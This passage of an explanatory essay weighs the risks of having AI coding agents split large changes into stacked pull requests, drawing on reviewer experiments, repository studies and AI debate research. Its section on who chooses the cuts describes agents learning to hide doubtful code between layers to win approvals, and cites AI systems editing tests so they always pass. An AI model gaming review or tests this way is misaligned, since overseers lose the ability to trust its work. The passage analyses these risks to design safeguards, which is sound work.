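Much of the trouble may come from missing information. When Xia and colleagues sent the agent a message describing the other, completed change, 82 percent of the runs recovered. In the shopping stack, renaming the field from `price` to `price_cents` would supply similar information. The line in the cards would then read `"$" + product.price_cents`, which looks wrong even to a reviewer who has never opened the catalogue.

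If the split is planned, the developer can settle these details when approving the plan. If the change is split after it is written, the developer can ask the agent to write down what data each pair of layers exchanges, then check that the two sides are consistent. The best places to cut are where little data passes between the layers and somebody can state exactly what it is. If nobody can, the two parts probably need to be reviewed together.

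### When splitting finds more defects

Whether a stack helps reviewers find more defects overall depends on what kinds of defect the change contains. Let L be the number of local defects, which a reviewer can see within one layer, and let I be the number of interaction defects, which need two or more layers. Splitting finds more defects in total if

```
L × (gain in local detection)  >  I × (loss in interaction detection)
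```

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers of one large pull request find 40 percent of local defects and 30 percent of interaction defects. With a stack, they read each layer more carefully and find 60 percent of the local ones, but they find only 10 percent of the interaction defects. Here are the expected results for two changes with ten defects each:

| Defects in the change | Found in one large pull request | Found in a stack |
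|---|---|---|
| 8 local, 2 interaction | 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8 | 4.8 + 0.2 = 5.0 |
| 4 local, 6 interaction | 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 |

In this example, splitting raises detection of local defects by 20 percentage points and lowers detection of interaction defects by 20, so reviewers catch more defects in the stack whenever local defects outnumber interaction defects. If splitting raised local detection by only 5 points and still lowered interaction detection by 20, they would catch more only if there were more than four local defects for every interaction defect. Only experiments with reviewers can show the real detection rates, including the rate for defects that span several places.

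The model treats all defects as equally harmful, which is unlikely. A misspelt label is a local defect, while the mug at $1250 is an interaction defect that could stop sales. In the first row of the table, reviewing the stack finds 1.6 more local defects and 0.4 fewer interaction defects than the single large review. If the average interaction defect does more than four times as much damage as the average local one, the single large review is better even in that case.

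L and I also depend on where the agent splits the change. If the catalogue and the cards were in the same layer, the price defect would be local, because one reviewer would see both lines in the same diff. Each additional split can turn local defects into interaction defects but never the reverse. Each one also presumably helps reviewers less, since someone who can follow 200 lines comfortably won't gain much from seeing 100. So beyond some point, further splitting should make review worse, and that point should come sooner in code whose parts are tightly connected.

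Splitting a change should make reviewers only slightly worse at catching interactions between layers if one person reviews the whole stack in a day, but much worse if four people review one layer each over two weeks.

### Reading the combined diff

A team can recover some of the loss by having somebody read the whole change once more before it merges. One command shows everything that the shopping stack adds to main, provided main hasn't moved since the last rebase:

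```
git diff main feat/grounded-ui
```

This is the diff that a single large pull request would have shown. Suppose, using the invented rates, that a last reading raises detection of interaction defects back to 30 percent and finds no further local defects. Reviewers of the stack then find 5.4 defects in the first case and 4.2 in the second, both more than they would find in the large pull request. In the second case, they would find as many as in the large pull request if the last reading raised interaction detection from 10 percent to only 17 percent.

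This comparison unfairly favors the stack, because somebody now reads every line twice. A fair test would give the reviewer of the large pull request the same extra time. Whoever does the last reading may also be tempted to skim, because it covers the same 1,721 lines that GitHub's reviewer put off, and every layer has already been approved.

The last reader might do better to follow one product from the catalogue to the card, asking at each boundary what the number means, than to reread everything. Following the product takes a few minutes and would find the price defect, but it wouldn't find an interaction that involves something other than the value being followed, such as the accumulated delay.

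### Flawed arguments with no visibly flawed step

Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI systems have faced a harder version of this problem. In debate, one method they have proposed, two AI systems argue about a question too complicated for a person to check. They break the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute further, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

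Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested the method with human debaters on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can object only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a correct argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

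They give an example from logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these must be false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding it.

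Spot checks work better when an argument can survive a few errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject support it. If an AI system says that two thirds of them do, and the claim is false, then it must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support. Checking a handful of those at random will probably find one. If it says that 50 papers out of 99 do, one misreported paper could reverse the result, so somebody has to check all 50. Most code is closer to the second case. Three sound layers don't make up for a pricing error in the fourth, so a team can't safely approve a stack after checking only some of its layers.

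Unlike an obfuscated argument, the price defect has no false step to find. Barnes and Christiano treat that as a separate problem, in which every claim is correct but the claims together are misleading. Their solution was to let the debaters also dispute which answer the claims support as a whole. The last reading of a combined diff has the same purpose. Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters exploited ambiguous words by deciding later what they had meant. Their remedy was to question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the argument continued. Similarly, a developer could separately ask the agent session that wrote the catalogue and the one that wrote the cards what unit `price` is in, then compare the answers.

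The analogy weakens because code can be run. A tester can discover that the shopping assistant is wrong without finding the faulty step, by asking it for a mug and seeing $1250 on the card. The stack then helps the developer diagnose the error, because they can inspect the price at each layer, but somebody still has to decide whether to change the catalogue or the cards.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses large pull requests as an example. One AI system writes the code and another looks for flaws. The reviewing system might claim that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the two then argue until the dispute narrows to a small factual question, such as which version of a library the live system uses. A person can answer that question without reading the pull request.

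If neither system can locate the flaw, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the burden of proof on the author. The reviewing system estimates how likely each supporting claim is to be true, and the author has to show that an estimate is wrong. For code, the author must supply enough reliable tests to make the whole change believable, even if no single test is decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some correct arguments that depend on every detail being right. Reviewers of a stack could likewise withhold approval of the feature until the tests cover it from end to end, even if they can't find a bug in any layer.

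Running the code only checks the cases somebody thinks to try. A large set of tests can miss an interaction that appears for one product in ten thousand, or only when two customers order at the same moment. Somebody also has to know the right answer, and an agent that misunderstands the prices may write a test that expects $1250. There may be no test at all for whether an attacker could misuse the search or whether the design will be easy to change next year. In those cases the reviewer still has to judge an argument, and the obfuscation problem applies almost unchanged.

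### Who chooses the cuts

Whoever splits a change into a stack decides where to cut it, how to order the layers and how to describe them, and so influences what each reviewer notices. This is true of humans as well as agents, but developers can train or instruct an agent to pursue a measurable target, and the obvious targets are poor ones.

If a rule says that no layer may exceed 200 lines, an agent can satisfy it by cutting wherever the count reaches 200, even in the middle of a calculation. Every diff is then small, but there may be more interactions between layers than necessary. A line limit only limits how much each reviewer has to read, which is half of the break-even comparison.

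Rewarding an agent for approvals could be worse. Some ways of splitting a change attract fewer objections than others, and the agent will learn to use them. It might put a doubtful line in a layer full of routine edits, or place a debatable design at the bottom of the stack, where reviewers approve it before they can see what it leads to. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever reviewers approve. Barnes and Christiano argue more generally that when nobody can check the true answer, incentives tend to reward answers that sound plausible to the people supervising. Deliberate cheating is also possible. Li and colleagues note that AI systems trained on slightly misconfigured programming tasks often cheat, for instance by editing tests so that they always pass.

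One safeguard is to have someone other than the agent choose or approve where the change is split, as in the planned splits that Sellers recommends. Another is to judge the agent on the finished feature, for example by the defects found after the merge, so that it gains nothing from hiding a problem between two diffs.

Li and colleagues build a further safeguard into their debate rules. One system divides a claim into parts, and its opponent may either dispute a part or object to the division itself, arguing that a small error in the parts would overturn the whole claim. If the objection is justified, the system that made the division loses, so it has a reason to look for one that tolerates small errors. Code reviewers could have a similar power. A reviewer who can't judge the cards without knowing what the catalogue stores should be able to reject the split and ask for the two layers together,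 even if neither diff has a fault.

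## Experiments with human reviewers

The detection rates in the break-even comparison were invented. Researchers have measured real rates by giving people code with known defects and counting how many they find. Their experiments show how people review small changes, divided changes and long lists of files, but provide much less evidence about defects that span two layers.

### One pull request or two

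In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) had 28 people review the same change, either whole or divided in two. The program was a Java arcade game of about 3,000 lines. The change gave one of the enemies new behaviour and moved a method that all the enemies share into a common parent class. It covered about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three defects in it.

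Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. Each group contained six professional developers, three PhD students and five master's students. Participants first added three small features to the game to learn its code, then reviewed the change on GitHub with no time limit while software recorded their screens.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
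|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Sound code reported as faulty | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false reports has a p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05. In one false report, a reviewer of the single pull request complained that a variable was never used, but it controlled how many times a loop ran.

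Even that result is shaky, because it rests on seven false reports in total and di Biase and colleagues chose not to correct for testing several outcomes at once. The usual correction for three kinds of comment would lower the significance threshold to 0.017, and the p-value of 0.03 is above that.

The screen recordings may explain this, though. People with two pull requests more often opened the surrounding code to see what called the changed lines and what those lines relied on. The smaller diffs seem to have left them more curious about the rest of the program. They didn't understand the purpose of the change any better than the other group, but the measure of understanding may have been too easy to reveal a difference. It asked only whether they agreed with four short statements about what the change contained, and both groups did well.

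Reviewers liked the split anyway. Those given two pull requests rated the change as better structured, and some of those given one asked the author to separate it. Surveys of developers' preferences could therefore show strong support for splitting even if it doesn't help reviewers find defects.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that splitting makes no difference to defects found. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent range for the effect of splitting, from 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better. That range excludes the 20-point gain in the invented example. But 100 lines is a short review, and someone who can follow all of it has little to gain from a split. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that larger changes might give a different result.

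Di Biase and colleagues also saw a possible drawback to splitting. Among the few people who found at least two defects, those with two pull requests took an average of 388 seconds to find the second after the first, compared with 263 seconds for the others. They attribute this to switching between pull requests. The comparison included only six people per group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If switching does slow reviewers, the delay could be greater in a four-layer stack, where a reviewer has to switch three times.

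### Parts chosen by a tool

Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, found that dividing composite changes into groups of related lines improved understanding. They gave 18 computer science students twelve composite changes from open-source Java projects. The students saw six changes listed file by file in one session and six divided into groups in the other, and half had the grouped version first. The students answered questions about what each change did, where it did it and whether anything looked wrong.

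One of the changes contained a real mistake. A developer had renamed a method's parameter from `force` to `forceOverwrite` but left the old name in the line that used it, so the new parameter had no effect. The project's tests didn't catch the mistake, and the developer fixed it soon afterwards. The grouped version showed those lines apart from the rest of the change, where a reader was more likely to notice that they didn't match.

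The students scored 18 percent higher on average with grouped lines than without (9.40 versus 7.94), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They also took 13 percent longer (about 41 minutes instead of 36), so some of the improvement may reflect longer reading. Tao and Kim attribute the extra time to the unfamiliar format.

These students benefited when di Biase's participants didn't, partly because Tao and Kim asked harder questions and had each student work with both formats, so differences in ability mattered less. The conditions were also more favourable. The changes averaged only 38 lines, and Tao and Kim used only those that their tool had divided exactly as human evaluators would. They proposed a further experiment that would give reviewers single-purpose changes that had been split needlessly. That would better test what can go wrong when an agent divides one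 feature into layers.

At Microsoft, Barnett, Bird and colleagues built a similar tool and asked 20 developers about how it had divided their changes. Sixteen agreed that the parts were correct and complete, according to a summary of *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015). The developers had written the code themselves, so they already knew what belonged together. Their agreement shows that a tool can find sensible boundaries, but it doesn't show that reviewers would find more defects.

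*Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) describes a tool that produces an intermediate version of the program containing only one related part of the change. Developers can test this version as well as read it, which makes it closer to a layer in a stack. Professional engineers at PayPal found the tool helpful for understanding and checking composite changes.

### Small changes and large ones

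The best experimental support for small pull requests comes from *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019). Fifty people, mostly professional developers, each reviewed one small change and two large ones to a text editor whose code they didn't know. They were told to look only for errors in how the program behaves. On average they found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent of those in the large ones.

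Baum and colleagues counted separately what they call delocalised defects, which require the reader to combine two or more places in the code. Their averages give these rates:

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects in one place found | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |
| Delocalised defects found | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |
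| Average time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

The defects differ from column to column, so some of these gaps may only mean that the large changes contained harder ones. To make a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues put the same type of defect in the small change and in change A. It was a call that passes two values in the wrong order. In the small change, it amounted to this:

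```
definition   columnMoved(from, to)
call         columnMoved(toIndex, fromIndex)
```

In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76 percent) found the defect. Change A contained two defects of this type. Of the 25 people who reviewed A as their first large change, nine (36 percent) found one and eight (32 percent) found the other. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment shows that people are better at connecting two lines when there is little else to read. In the small change, the definition and the call were a few lines apart on the same page, so the result does not prove that stacks also help with interaction defects. If an agent put the definition in the first layer and the call in the fourth, each reviewer would have less to read but would see only one of the two lines. The experiment did not test this arrangement. The result does support choosing small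 layers that keep closely connected lines together.

Part of the advantage of a small change may be that reviewers are willing to read it slowly. At the small change's rate of 16 seconds per line, change A would have taken more than two hours, but reviewers spent about 24 minutes on it. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because everyone reviewed the small change first, while still getting used to the tool, and because much of change A was moved code. Still, of all the factors that Baum and colleagues measured, review time had the strongest link with the number of defects found. Each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect. A team that splits a change but expects reviewers to finish in the same total time may see little of the improvement.

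It is also unclear whether reviewers would keep up the slower pace through a whole stack. The participants spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and found 3.7 defects, but spent only 21 minutes on their second and found 3.0. Baum and colleagues randomised the order of the two changes, so the second wasn't simply the easier one. A person who reads four layers in a row could tire in much the same way and would review the top layer least well. Reading one layer a day might avoid the fatigue, but the reviewer could forget what the lower layers contained.

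These figures include only the people who finished. Another 37 quit during one of the large reviews, and they had done worse on the small change than those who finished. The drop in performance on large changes might have been greater if they had stayed.

### Holding two pieces of code in mind

Forty-five of the participants also took a test of working memory, the short-term memory that people use while processing information. They remembered a series of letters while doing arithmetic between them. People with higher scores tended to find more delocalised defects, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For defects in one place, the correlation was practically zero.

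That pattern makes sense if finding a delocalised defect means remembering one piece of code while reading another. It also suggests that spreading the pieces over several pull requests would make these defects harder to find, since the reviewer has to remember the code for longer. But the relationship is weak (0.24), and although a good memory seemed to help, many people with high scores still missed these defects. Baum and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that large changes hurt people with low scores more than others, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers of large changes were overloaded or had just made less effort.

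A special reading method may not solve the problem either. Baum and colleagues recount experiments by Dunsmore and others in which a technique designed for finding delocalised defects didn't significantly raise the share of them that reviewers found. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier suggestion to follow one product from the catalogue to the card, which is more specific than a general reading technique but which nobody has tested.

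Another possibility is to show the code in a better order. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli present a theory of how to order it. Two of its principles are to keep related parts as close together as possible and to provide information before the reader needs it. Closeness takes priority when the two conflict, and two parts are closest when they are on the screen at the same time.

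Reading a stack from the bottom up gives reviewers information before they need it, but it separates related lines that are in different layers. Under the theory's ranking, this separation is a more serious fault than giving information too late.

The evidence for the theory is inconclusive. In the 2019 experiment, reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects per hour with the orders that were better according to the theory and 7.0 with the worse ones. Reviewers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance, and fewer people finished than the researchers had planned.

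Somewhat better evidence supports looking over the whole change before examining its details. Di Biase and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues (2006) in which people who spent too little time on a first reading of all the code took longer to find defects. A second team repeated the experiment and got a similar result. Both experiments used ordinary code rather than stacks, but the finding fits GitHub's advice to read the whole stack before reviewing it.

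### The first file and the last

Reviewers don't spread their attention evenly over a long diff. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested this with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half the participants.

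One defect was in a discount rule. Members at levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get 10 percent off, but the code tested whether the level was greater than 2, so members at level 2 got nothing. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61 percent) found it. When the file came last, 18 of 50 (36 percent) did. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect when the file came last.

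For the other defect, a missing `break` statement that gave British customers the wrong shipping cost, the rates were 52 percent when its file came first and 43 percent when it came last. A gap of that size could be due to chance. The position effect may depend on the type of defect, or it may exist for both defects but be too small to detect for this one.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them still said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects, so teams can't rely on reviewers to notice that their attention has faded.

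This loss of attention to later files is probably the clearest experimental argument for stacks. Splitting a change into four layers gives it four first files, so code that would have been near the end of a long diff can be at the start of a short one. The loss of attention appeared even in a change of only about 250 lines, far smaller than GitHub's shopping assistant. But layers also have an order, and if one person reviews them all in a single sitting, they may neglect the top layer as they would have neglected the last file. An experiment could check this by moving the same defect between layers, as Fregnan and colleagues moved it between files.

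Other ways to direct reviewers' attention take less work. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers often follow that order. In slides on an earlier study, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools show the most problematic files first, or that authors tell reviewers where to start. Checklists may also help. Horizons reports that checklists made the search for errors more efficient in a University of Zurich study with 70 participants. GitHub's tutorial gives the reviewer of each layer a list of questions, so if its stack did improve review, the questions might be part of the reason.

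Reviewers also tend to read whatever the tool shows them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports live trials of a system that suggested a fix when a reviewer left a comment. When reviewers could see the fixes, they spent 5.5 percent longer looking at the change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. In a second trial, the fixes were hidden until reviewers clicked, and the increase disappeared. A stack similarly hides the other layers' lines by default. This should save reviewers time, but it probably also means that many won't open the other layers to look for interactions.

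### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

Most of these participants assumed that a person had written the code they reviewed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code differently when they think an AI system wrote it. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, while a device tracked their eyes. Some passages were labelled as generated by a language model, with the prompt it had supposedly received. In fact, people had written all the code before October 2021. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so only their beliefs about the code differed.

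Participants looked at labelled code for longer. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, but it made little difference for very short passages. Their eyes jumped the same distance between resting points whether or not the code was labelled. Shorter jumps usually mean closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without examining it more thoroughly.

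That conclusion is a little too pessimistic. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them the participants found. They cite earlier research in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Time was also the strongest factor in Baum's experiment, so the additional seconds may well have been useful.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as documentation, while others looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. This gives some support to Sellers's advice to state the purpose of each layer, since reviewers evidently use such a statement when they have one. However, a reviewer who relies too heavily on the prompt could approve code that follows it even when the prompt itself is mistaken.

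Khojah and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. If reviewers of agent-written stacks do the same, that is another reason to follow Sellers and keep each layer's tests in that layer.

Some of Khojah's participants thought an AI system's mistakes were more likely to appear where pieces of code meet than inside a single piece. The experiment couldn't test this because every pull request was one self-contained file. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 developers worked in a more realistic setting, a large open-source project, but their task was to fix bugs with help from a colleague or GitHub Copilot. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people review a large agent-written feature both whole and in parts.

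### No test of a true stack

None of these experiments used a stack in which later layers depend on earlier ones, and in most cases the researchers deliberately avoided that kind of dependence. Tao and Kim's tool groups two changed lines together if it detects that one depends on the other, so its groups should be independent. Di Biase and colleagues separated two purposes that had been mixed in one change. Fregnan and colleagues made sure their two faulty files were unconnected, and Khojah and colleagues removed code that relied on other files.

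These choices made sense for isolating one cause at a time, but they mean that research on dividing changes mostly covers composite changes rather than single features with interdependent parts, such as the shopping assistant. Experiments that remove the connections between parts can't measure how many defects reviewers miss in those connections.

The participants also reviewed alone, usually in one sitting, and saw every part of the change. This setup resembles one person reading a whole stack in an afternoon. It doesn't cover rebases or stacks in which several people each approve one layer.

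A proper test would use a feature of about a thousand lines, with some defects planted inside single layers and others between layers. One group would review it as a single pull request, another would review the full stack, and in a third each person would review only one layer. Every group would need the same total reviewing time, so that a stack didn't do better merely because people spent longer on it.

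An experiment needs nearly 100 reviews per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share of reviewers who find a particular defect. Planting several defects reduces that number somewhat. Di Biase and colleagues had 14 people per group. Fregnan and colleagues attracted 372 visitors to their online experiment but got only 106 usable reviews, even though participants had to read only five short files.

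## Records of real reviews

Researchers who plant defects in code know how many there are to find, but nobody knows how many a real pull request contains. GitHub records how large each change was, how long it waited, how many comments it received and whether it was merged. If a change merged within an hour and without a comment, the code may have been excellent or the reviewer may never have read it, and there is no way to tell which from the record. Still, there are millions of real reviews, and they involve deadlines, colleagues and consequences that experiments lack.

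### Size and review before agents

Advice about pull request size often includes a set of defect detection rates. According to the version in Knaisoma's *code review bottleneck*, reviewers catch defects in 87 percent of changes under 100 lines, and the rate falls step by step to 28 percent of changes above 1,000 lines. Knaisoma cites no study for these figures, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

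Calculating a detection rate from real reviews requires counting the defects that reviewers missed, and many of those are never found. The wording is also odd, because taken literally it means that nearly nine in ten small changes contain a defect and that a reviewer catches it. The rate for small changes is much higher than in experiments such as Baum's, where people found 59 percent of the defects in a very small change. Baum's results support the general claim that reviewers catch a larger share of defects in smaller changes, but the 87 and 28 percent figures are not a sound basis for estimating what a stack would gain.

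Knaisoma also recommends reviewing 200 to 400 lines in about an hour, and credits this to the software company SmartBear's analysis of 2,500 pull requests. At that pace, 9 to 18 seconds per line, GitHub's 1,721-line shopping assistant would take four to nine hours to review, and each of its four layers one to two hours. The stack doesn't reduce the total time, but it divides the work into sittings that a person could plausibly complete.

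Merge times are weaker evidence for keeping changes small. Kudrjavets and other researchers reported in 2022 that a pull request's size is only weakly correlated with how quickly it merges. This isn't very surprising, because much of that time is spent waiting. If a reviewer takes two days to open a pull request and 20 minutes to read it, halving the diff saves about ten minutes.

### Small changes are often easy changes

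Even a strong correlation between size and merge time wouldn't show that splitting a change speeds up review. Small changes tend to be easy, such as a new label or a corrected price, while large ones more often involve design decisions. Difficulty is then a confounder, because it affects both size and review time and so makes them correlated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy change takes one day to merge and a hard one takes five, whatever their size:

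| | Easy changes | Hard changes | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pull requests | 80% | 20% | 1.8 days |
| Large pull requests | 20% | 80% | 4.2 days |

In this example, small pull requests merge more than twice as fast on average, although size has no effect on merge time. A developer who saw the averages might split a large, hard change into four small ones and expect each to merge in 1.8 days. Each would take five days, because the design would be as hard to judge as before.

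Developers who take the trouble to write small pull requests may also test them better. The review can change a pull request's size, for example when a reviewer asks for more tests.

A comparison published by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work, shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Over 53 days in early 2026, the company compared 18 of its developers who used an automated reviewer called Bugbot with 54 who didn't. The Bugbot users' pull requests averaged 268 lines, compared with 1,481 for the others, and they shipped about twice as many pull requests each (38.2 compared with 18.4).

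Multiplying the two averages gives about 10,000 lines per user and 27,000 per non-user, so the users shipped more pull requests but much less code. These averages don't show that small pull requests make people more productive, because neither pull requests nor lines of code measure useful work. Stacking affects such statistics in the same way. A team that delivers one feature as four layers records four pull requests at a quarter of the average size without building anything extra.

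The users also waited less for a first review, 0.2 hours instead of 0.6, but Jellyfish counted reviews by bots, and these developers were using a review bot. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in other ways. Reviewers requested changes at almost the same rate in both groups, 3.1 and 3.4 percent. That could mean that size didn't affect the quality of the code, or that reviewers skimmed the large changes and missed more problems.

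### How large agents' pull requests are

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They collected 567 pull requests that developers had created with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and matched them with 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same 157 open-source projects. This controls for differences between developers and between projects, but not between tasks, because the developers chose which tasks to give to the agent.

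The agent's pull requests were small. They added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for pull requests written by people, and both kinds changed a median of two files. The agent's descriptions were much longer, with a median of 355 words compared with 56. Most of these changes were too small to benefit from being split into a stack, although agents now take on far larger tasks than they did in early 2025.

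Watanabe and colleagues also sorted a sample of the merged pull requests by purpose. Of the 213 written by the agent, 85 (39.9 percent) had more than one purpose, compared with 27 of the 221 written by people (12.2 percent). This suggests that agents produce many composite changes, but the figure needs some care because the study counted tests as a separate purpose. A new feature delivered with its tests therefore had two purposes, and combinations of this kind were the most common. Sellers recommends keeping a feature and its tests together in one layer.

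Forty of the agent's pull requests included work on tests. Even if all 40 were among the 85 and were excluded, the other 45 would still be 21 percent of the sample, well above the figure for people. So the agent did mix purposes more often, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* plots the average number of lines added per pull request at each company, week by week, against how regularly the company's engineers used AI tools. The fitted trend rises from 74.8 added lines at no use to 88.4 at full use, an increase of 18.2 percent. This result is widely repeated as a finding that AI-assisted pull requests are 18 percent larger, but Jellyfish didn't compare AI-assisted pull requests with others.

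A company-level trend can't show which pull requests grew. The companies that used AI most also wrote more TypeScript and Python, and the same feature can take a different number of lines in different languages. Jellyfish compared the 25 percent of companies that used AI most with the 25 percent that used it least. Added lines differed by 11 percent, and the average number of files was nearly the same (3.9 and 3.8).

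Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that Faros AI, another analytics company, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025 and found that pull requests were 154 percent larger on teams that used AI heavily. The other company's figure was 18 percent. The average growth in size is uncertain because these estimates are so far apart, and because both companies sell measurement tools and compared groups that had chosen how much AI to use.

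The average also matters less than it seems to. A pull request that adds 88 lines doesn't need to be split. Stacks are for the rare change of a thousand lines or more, and such changes can become more common while the average stays low. It would be much more useful to count pull requests above 500 or 1,000 lines before and after a team adopted agents.

### Rejections, and what they leave out

Maintainers rarely give size as the reason for rejecting a change, though they might if large changes were overwhelming reviewers. In Watanabe's sample, maintainers merged 83.8 percent of the agent's pull requests and 91 percent of people's. They closed 92 of the agent's without merging, only three of them (3.3 percent) for being too large. Size was still one of the more common stated reasons, because 59 of the 92 had no explanation. Eleven were closed in favor of another solution, and developers had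 opened five only to run automatic checks.

Watanabe and colleagues quote the developer who closed one of the three pull requests "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs to make reviews more manageable".

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more agents. They read 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people, all in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Size was the main reason for eight of the 545 agent rejections (1.5 percent) and for none of the people's.

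That contrast is weak. If people's pull requests had the same 1.5 percent rate, there would be about a one in five chance of finding none among 109. Seven of the eight came from a single agent, Claude Code, so they may reflect how developers were using that tool in 2025. About two thirds of all the rejections also had no stated reason.

Both teams also excluded pull requests that were still open. Watanabe and colleagues found 797 pull requests and dropped the 54 open ones as work in progress. Some may have been, but a large change also stays open when nobody wants to review it. A study of rejections would miss GitHub's reviewer, who keeps putting off the 1,721-line change, and any reviewer who gives up and approves such a change without reading it. Rejection records therefore cover only a small part of the problems that stacks are supposed to fix.

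*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) covers 9,427 agent pull requests from 1,391 open-source projects. Developers merged 6,819 of them, and only 1,501 of those (22 percent) had any review comments. On average, about three quarters were merged exactly as the agent had written them. The lack of comments or edits doesn't prove carelessness, because a correct ten-line fix needs neither. Occasional contributors were more likely than core developers to merge an agent's work without running CI, which is more worrying.

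Agent pull requests also often have only one reviewer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that in open-source projects from May to July 2025, a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's code in 78.9 percent of cases. A lone developer would at least see every layer of a stack but could not divide the layers among colleagues, so any benefit would have to come from better concentration.

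### Firms before and after they adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about agents' effect on review. It uses records from Jellyfish's customers that combine GitHub activity with calendars, staff information and data from Jira, a task-tracking program. The paper has several versions, which use different data. The August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 445 million events at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

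Chen and Stratton's method, called staggered difference-in-differences, exploits the fact that firms adopted agents at different times. Suppose Firm A adopts them in June and Firm B waits until December. Between spring and autumn, the average review at Firm A goes from 10 hours to 16, and at Firm B from 10 to 12:

```
change at Firm A (agents)        16 − 10 = 6 hours
change at Firm B (not yet)       12 − 10 = 2 hours
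estimated effect of agents        6 − 2  = 4 hours
```

Subtracting Firm B's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both firms, such as a busy season. Comparing each firm with its own past also removes lasting differences between them. The method works only if both firms would have changed by the same amount without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is reasonable because legal approval, security checks and pilot schemes take longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

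The main estimates are the August review figures in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) and Woodruff's November figures.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time from submission to merge | +49% | |
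| Time from submission to approval | | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

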